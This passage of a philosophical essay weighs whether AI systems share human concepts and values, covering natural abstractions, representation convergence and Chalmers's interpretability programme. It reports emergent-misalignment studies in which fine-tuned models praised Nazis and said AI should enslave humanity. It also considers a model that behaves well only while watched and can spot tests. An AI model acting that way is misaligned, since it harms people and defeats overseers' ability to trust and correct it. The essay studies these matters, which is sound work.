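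- **Redundancy.** Either region is enough by itself to work out the temperature, so T = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Real gases meet them only approximately, and the theorem allows for small errors.

Suppose Bob uses another variable that also satisfies mediation. His variable must then account for everything the two regions have in common. This includes the temperature, since we can read it off either region, so his variable must determine the temperature.

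Alice has this guarantee only if her variable is a natural latent. Bob might use the complete state of region 1 as his variable, which satisfies mediation trivially because it leaves nothing about region 1 to find out. Alice's variable is then a function of his only if she can work it out from region 1 alone. Since Bob might equally have chosen region 2, she must be able to work it out from either region alone, which is the redundancy condition.

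The theorem is of limited help with human values, because there may be no natural latent to find. Whether a patient is well might explain why his blood test and his appearance usually match, but his appearance doesn't always reveal whether he is well, so redundancy fails. The hospital's machine had trouble with the patients who looked well but weren't.

Alice and Bob must also agree in advance about how to divide up what they observe and about what to expect. Someone who expects emeralds to be green after *t* and someone who expects them to be grue make different predictions, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Because the theorem assumes shared expectations, it can't supply the bias towards green that Lewis wanted from natural properties.

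Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that a translation exists. If Bob keeps track of every molecule in region 1, the temperature is a function of what he represents, but he may never have singled it out. To find it in his representation, we would have to know which calculation to perform on a huge number of velocities. Wentworth and Lorell accept that the agents would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

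### The things people value and the valuing of them

Wentworth thinks it very likely that the things people care about are natural abstractions. He is less sure that human values themselves are a natural abstraction, mainly because they differ so much between distant cultures. A machine could have excellent concepts of illness, pain and death without any concept that captures how people weigh a longer life against a more comfortable one.

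In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth traces much of his disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a far more pessimistic AI safety researcher, to the natural abstraction hypothesis. As Wentworth understands him, Yudkowsky expects AI systems to think in concepts fundamentally alien to ours, at least where it matters. Wentworth gives this a probability of about 10–20%. If it were true, he argues, a machine couldn't follow instructions faithfully, because it couldn't represent what our words mean. A machine with the goal of keeping "humans" around would apply its own version of the concept, and might replace us with something that fitted that version and took fewer resources.

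In a reply on the same page, one commenter says that machines may well have a recognizable concept of electrons, but that their "reflective" concepts are likely to differ from ours much more. A concept is reflective if its boundary depends on what goes on inside the thinker. *Easy to understand* is an example because it depends on who is trying to understand, and a machine that never makes an effort might sort problems quite differently. The commenter considers human values heavily reflective. Another commenter supports this by noting that people care about their own pain and delight and want some control over their own futures, unlike a robot that only minimizes the amount of blue in the universe.

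Against this, another commenter argues that to predict people well, a machine has to represent whatever their behaviour depends on, including their values. Even people's confused attempts to say what they value are easier to predict if you know what they are trying to say, just as students' mistakes are easier to predict if you know the right answer. This seems a good reason to expect *some* representation of human values in a machine that models people. But the commenter sees little reason to expect the machine's own goals to relate to that representation in a way we would like.

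A good predictor might also represent human values in several ways. It could keep track of what people choose, what they say they want, and what they would want after more thought, and nothing in the machine would show which of these are the values we meant. *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* suggests that the most natural abstraction is a minimal one, containing only what the various models of our values have in common, and that a powerful machine could safely pursue it. A commenter objects that this minimal abstraction would not be the set of values we wanted the machine to pursue. The objection seems right, because what all the models of patients' values have in common might leave out their wish to be free to leave the hospital.

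### Comparing the insides of different models

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. It predicts that as neural networks become more capable, their representations will converge on a shared model of reality, even when some networks learn from pictures and others from text.

A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures closest to it in the vision model's space. They then found the ten captions closest to its own caption in the language model's space, and counted how many of those captions belonged to the ten pictures. If three did, the score for that picture was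 0.3. They found that the average score was higher for more capable language models.

Some of the evidence for convergence was an artifact of measurement. Larger networks represent each input with more numbers and have more layers to compare, and both raise similarity scores even when two representations are unrelated. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for this by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and counting only the similarity beyond what shuffled pairs produced. Across 204 pairs of models, the correction reduced the correlation between the language model's ability and one measure of overall similarity from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation between ability and the proportion of shared neighbours stayed at about 0.85. They concluded that models are converging on which things are close to each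 other, but not on how far apart things are.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that even this overstates the agreement. In a collection of 1,024 items, a vision model and a language model may both match a car with the only other car, because nothing closer is available. In a larger collection, the vision model can find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When ten nearest neighbours were compared for each item, the average agreement score for one such pair of models was 0.135 in the original collection and 0.008 in a collection of 15 million. Two vision models or two language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. Agreement between vision and language models held steady only when the number of neighbours grew with the collection, to 1% of all items. More detailed captions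 increased agreement, but not beyond 100 to 250 words.

Models that learn from different kinds of data form similar broad categories but organize the details differently. This matters for values because many of the distinctions people care about are details. Two models could both separate hospitals from restaurants but group patients differently.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming, but finds no consensus about what the representations are converging to. One difficulty is that "the same representation" can mean many things. If we require all distances to be identical, models of different sizes generally can't match at all. But if we allow enough ways of transforming one model's space into another's, almost any two models will match on a small sample, as *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*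 (2026) points out. Newman made much the same objection to Russell in 1928, showing that any collection of the right size can have any given structure. A match in structure also doesn't show what either representation is about. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), the Platonic hypothesis needs a further criterion for what fixes content, or we risk mistaking a coincidental correlation for a representation.

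### Shared data and human instruments

Other critics accept that models converge but deny that this reveals which properties are natural. Vision models learn from photographs that people thought worth taking, and language models learn from what people thought worth writing, often about the same things. Cameras record roughly the wavelengths that human eyes can see, and the photographs show many dogs and chairs but no quarks. A network that learned only from simulations of folding proteins might form concepts that people would not recognize. These critics think even temperature is a weaker example than it looks, because describing a gas by its temperature involves choosing how coarsely to describe it.

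The experiments can't rule out that the models agree because they all learned from human pictures or human text, so they don't give clear evidence for Lewis's objectively natural properties. This is partly good news for anyone who wants machines to share our concepts, since training on human data may produce human concepts whether or not those concepts pick out natural properties. But the agreement might not last if later systems learned mostly from other data.

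Researchers have found some structure in how language models represent morality. *Moral foundations* are a psychological classification of moral concerns, such as care and sanctity. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) looked for a direction in each model's representation space corresponding to each foundation. It compared the directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The average cosine was 0.26 for the moral foundations and 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts, which suggests that the models represent the foundations as distinct but related. The study tested only models from the OLMo family. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models recover the distinctions between moral concerns found in human-labelled text.

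Sharing these distinctions doesn't guarantee the same verdicts. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) describes tests of 13 models in six languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Spanish. The models' moral judgments varied substantially with the language of the question, but the reasoning behind them varied much less. This is roughly what we would expect if Wentworth is right that moral concepts are easier to share than values.

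### What a model learns from bad code

Another way to study a model's evaluative concepts is to teach it something narrow and see what else changes. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe an effect they first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training it further on 6,000 requests for help with code, each answered with code that contained an unmentioned security flaw. They then asked the model eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

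About 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned. Some recommended crimes or praised the Nazis, and others said that AI should enslave humanity. The original model gave no such answers. The figure was about 50% for GPT-4.1, a later model. Betley and colleagues call this *emergent misalignment*.

In control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training a model to comply with harmful requests. Fine-tuning on the same insecure code also didn't have it when the user had asked for such code, for instance to teach a class about security. The researchers suggest that the intention the model appears to have in the training examples matters, not just the code.

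The training data fit many rules, just as the emeralds observed so far fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". These rules include "write insecure code", "do harm", and the gerrymandered "do harm in code and be helpful otherwise". The fine-tuned models generalized part of the way towards "do harm", as though bad code and bad advice were the same kind of thing. This is some evidence that the models have an evaluative concept, or at least something that applies across subjects as an evaluative concept would.

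In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for this common element in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before anyone had trained it to misbehave. The model processed the same responses twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as careful. The resulting differences in its internal activity lay along similar directions in four unrelated subjects. Removing these similar directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to none, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding the similar directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

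This experiment separates whether a model has a concept from how that concept affects its behaviour. The original model already distinguished reckless speakers from careful ones, yet none of its 400 answers to the standard questions was misaligned. If Nadaf is right, the model already had the concept of recklessness, and fine-tuning changed how it affected the model's behaviour.

There are reasons to be cautious about Nadaf's results. They come from one model, and removing the directions also stopped that model from learning the narrow task. The control, which used the same insecure code but gave it an educational purpose, also didn't work as it had for Betley and colleagues. Models fine-tuned on the educational version gave misaligned answers 4.5–8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8–5.2% for those fine-tuned on the insecure code alone.

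In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that fine-tuning gives a model an evil character. They collected 822 prompts that a malicious assistant could answer harmfully and measured how far each was from the fine-tuning data in the original model's space. The farther away a prompt was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. They also rewrote medical advice as code, and code as advice, while keeping the content the same. Format changes like these reduced misalignment by about half on average.

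They found no single direction for misalignment. In one model, the directions produced by bad medical advice and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but for bad medical advice and insecure code it was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice raised its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%. This is hard to reconcile with Nadaf's finding that unrelated subjects, including code, share a common core. The two studies used different models and extracted their directions differently, which may explain some of the conflict.

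Other results suggest that the effect is messier than a change of values. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that fine-tuning strengthens internal features connected with manipulation, sarcasm and role-play, and weakens those connected with refusal and empathy. But most of the features that changed the most had no obvious connection to alignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the apparent reversal of misalignment with only a few good examples was largely due to differences in response length.

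The experiments support the modest conclusion that language models roughly distinguish well-meant from malicious help, and that this distinction carries over from one subject to another. Betley and colleagues found that models gave more misaligned answers when a question was laid out as Python code, so their distinction seems to depend on format in a way that a person's concept of harm wouldn't.

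### Chalmers's programme

In experiments like these, researchers find a direction or feature and label it "care", "persona" or "misalignment". What makes one label correct and another incorrect? Lewis asked this question about Karl, and in 2025 the philosopher David Chalmers applied it to AI systems.

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* sets out a programme for discovering a system's propositional attitudes, including its beliefs, goals and probabilities. This requires knowing how the active concepts combine, because a system in which *kill* and *humans* are both active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". It also requires knowing the system's attitude to the resulting proposition. A system that represents the proposition that banks often refuse loans to a certain group might believe it or be trying to make it true.

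Chalmers's central challenge is *thought logging*, building systems that record another system's most relevant attitudes over time. The log would be a version of Ao for a machine. A neural network would encode the attitudes active at a given moment in its current activity. Its weights would encode attitudes that are merely available, like a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France.

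Like Lewis, and unlike Davidson, Chalmers admits internal mechanisms as evidence. In one respect, his interpreter is better placed than anyone trying to interpret a real person. Lewis could only imagine someone who knew P, all the physical facts about a person, but researchers with access to a network can inspect every weight, rerun the network on different inputs, and change one part at a time. They have something close to P, but no agreed set of constraints for working out from it what the network believes, desires and means.

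One method Chalmers assesses is probing, in which researchers train a simple classifier to predict something from a network's activity, such as whether the sentence it is processing is true. But if people supplied the labels, the classifier might have found where the network represents "people would call this true" rather than "this is true", just as the hospital's machine might have learned to recognize people who look well. More labels of the same kind won't distinguish the two. Testing the classifier on false sentences that people believe would help. So would altering the activity to see whether the network then acts as if the sentence were false, or only as if people would deny it. These tests apply Lewis's principles of fit to the network.

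Chalmers wants to avoid deciding whether AI systems have minds, so he uses a broad notion of generalized attitudes. A thermostat can have them, since it plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 degrees as its goal.

Some philosophers think that language models may have ordinary beliefs and desires. According to *interpretationism*, a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald observe that an interpretationist can attribute these attitudes to language models, which would explain how a model can make up a new name and use it to refer to something. They add that on this view very simple creatures could have attitudes, and that having them doesn't require consciousness.

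Emergent misalignment shows that "explains its behaviour well" can be a demanding test. Li and colleagues found that the harmfulness of models fine-tuned on insecure code faded as prompts became less like the training data. When they simply instructed models to be evil, harmfulness had no consistent relation to that similarity. A desire to do harm should affect behaviour wherever there is an opportunity, so it explains the fine-tuned models' behaviour less well than the hypothesis that they have partly generalized from their examples. We might still attribute the desire to a character that the model sometimes plays, but then we need some way to tell the character's attitudes from the model's.

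### Alien contents

A thought log is useful only if people can read it. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that sophisticated AI systems plausibly have *alien* contents, which human beings do not or cannot express. For example, a program that plays Go might sort positions by a feature no player has noticed, and that feature might guide its moves as the thought "this group is safe" guides a human player's. Cappelen and Dever also consider whether AI systems might get their contents in a different way from us, because they come about so differently. If so, Lewis's principles may not apply to them, since he drew those principles from what everybody knows about people.

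Chalmers can accommodate some of this. He expects that we may need new categories of attitude for AI systems, and he allows contents that no sentence expresses, like those of a mouse's mental map. But if a model's goal appears in the log only as an enormous set of possible worlds, readers won't know whether to worry.

Lewis's theory also allows for alien contents. He thought there were vastly more properties than anyone could name, and a preference for natural ones needn't favour those that humans have words for. A machine might think about a highly natural property that we haven't discovered, just as we once hadn't discovered quark colour. Charity counts against interpretations with alien contents, because it favours those on which the machine believes and wants what we would. An interpreter who relied heavily on charity would tend to find human thoughts in the Go program whether or not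 they were there.

The natural abstraction hypothesis limits how much a machine's concepts could differ from ours, but only for things like temperature, which affect many parts of the world. It gives us less reason to expect a machine to agree with us about what makes a Go position promising or a life worth living.

### Charity towards a machine

Under Lewis's improved version of charity, we ask what we would believe and want if we had lived Karl's life. This gives fairly sensible results for a language model's beliefs. The model's evidence includes a lot of text in which emeralds are green, and if it expected them to be grue, its predictions would soon start to go wrong after *t*. Before *t*, we should still, by charity, credit it with believing that they are green, as we do with people.

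The question hardly makes sense for a model's desires, because it is hard to say what we would want if we had no body and had spent our lives predicting text. Wanting soup is normal for Karl, but in a language model it would be as strange as a person wanting a saucer of mud. Schwarz's list of things that people don't want for their own sake doesn't help, because it covers only human beings, and nobody knows enough to write one for machines. We also can't assume that a model wants to do what its training examples showed, since Betley and colleagues trained a model on examples of insecure code and it praised Nazis as well. Williams's alternative is to prefer whichever interpretation makes the subject most reasonable, which would have us look for a good reason for the praise.

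Lewis's idea that Karl's kind helps determine what he believes and desires is more useful here. If a fine-tuned model belongs to the same kind as the model it came from, we can treat it like the defective calculator. The state that used to represent reckless speakers may still do so, even though it now leads to reckless answers. This would explain how a model can keep its concepts while its behaviour changes. But the explanation works only if the original model counts as typical of the kind, and the trainers could just as easily make a million copies of the altered one.

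Charity also rules out suspicious interpretations of people that we may not want it to rule out for machines. Suppose a nurse has always treated her patients well. We could interpret her as wanting them to be well, or as wanting them to be well *only while somebody is checking*. We dismiss the second interpretation unless we have some special reason to believe it, because that would be an odd thing to want. It might not be odd in a machine whose training rewarded only the results that somebody checked. We could test the machine by giving it evidence that nobody was watching, but if it could tell that this was a test, it would treat the patients well on either interpretation.
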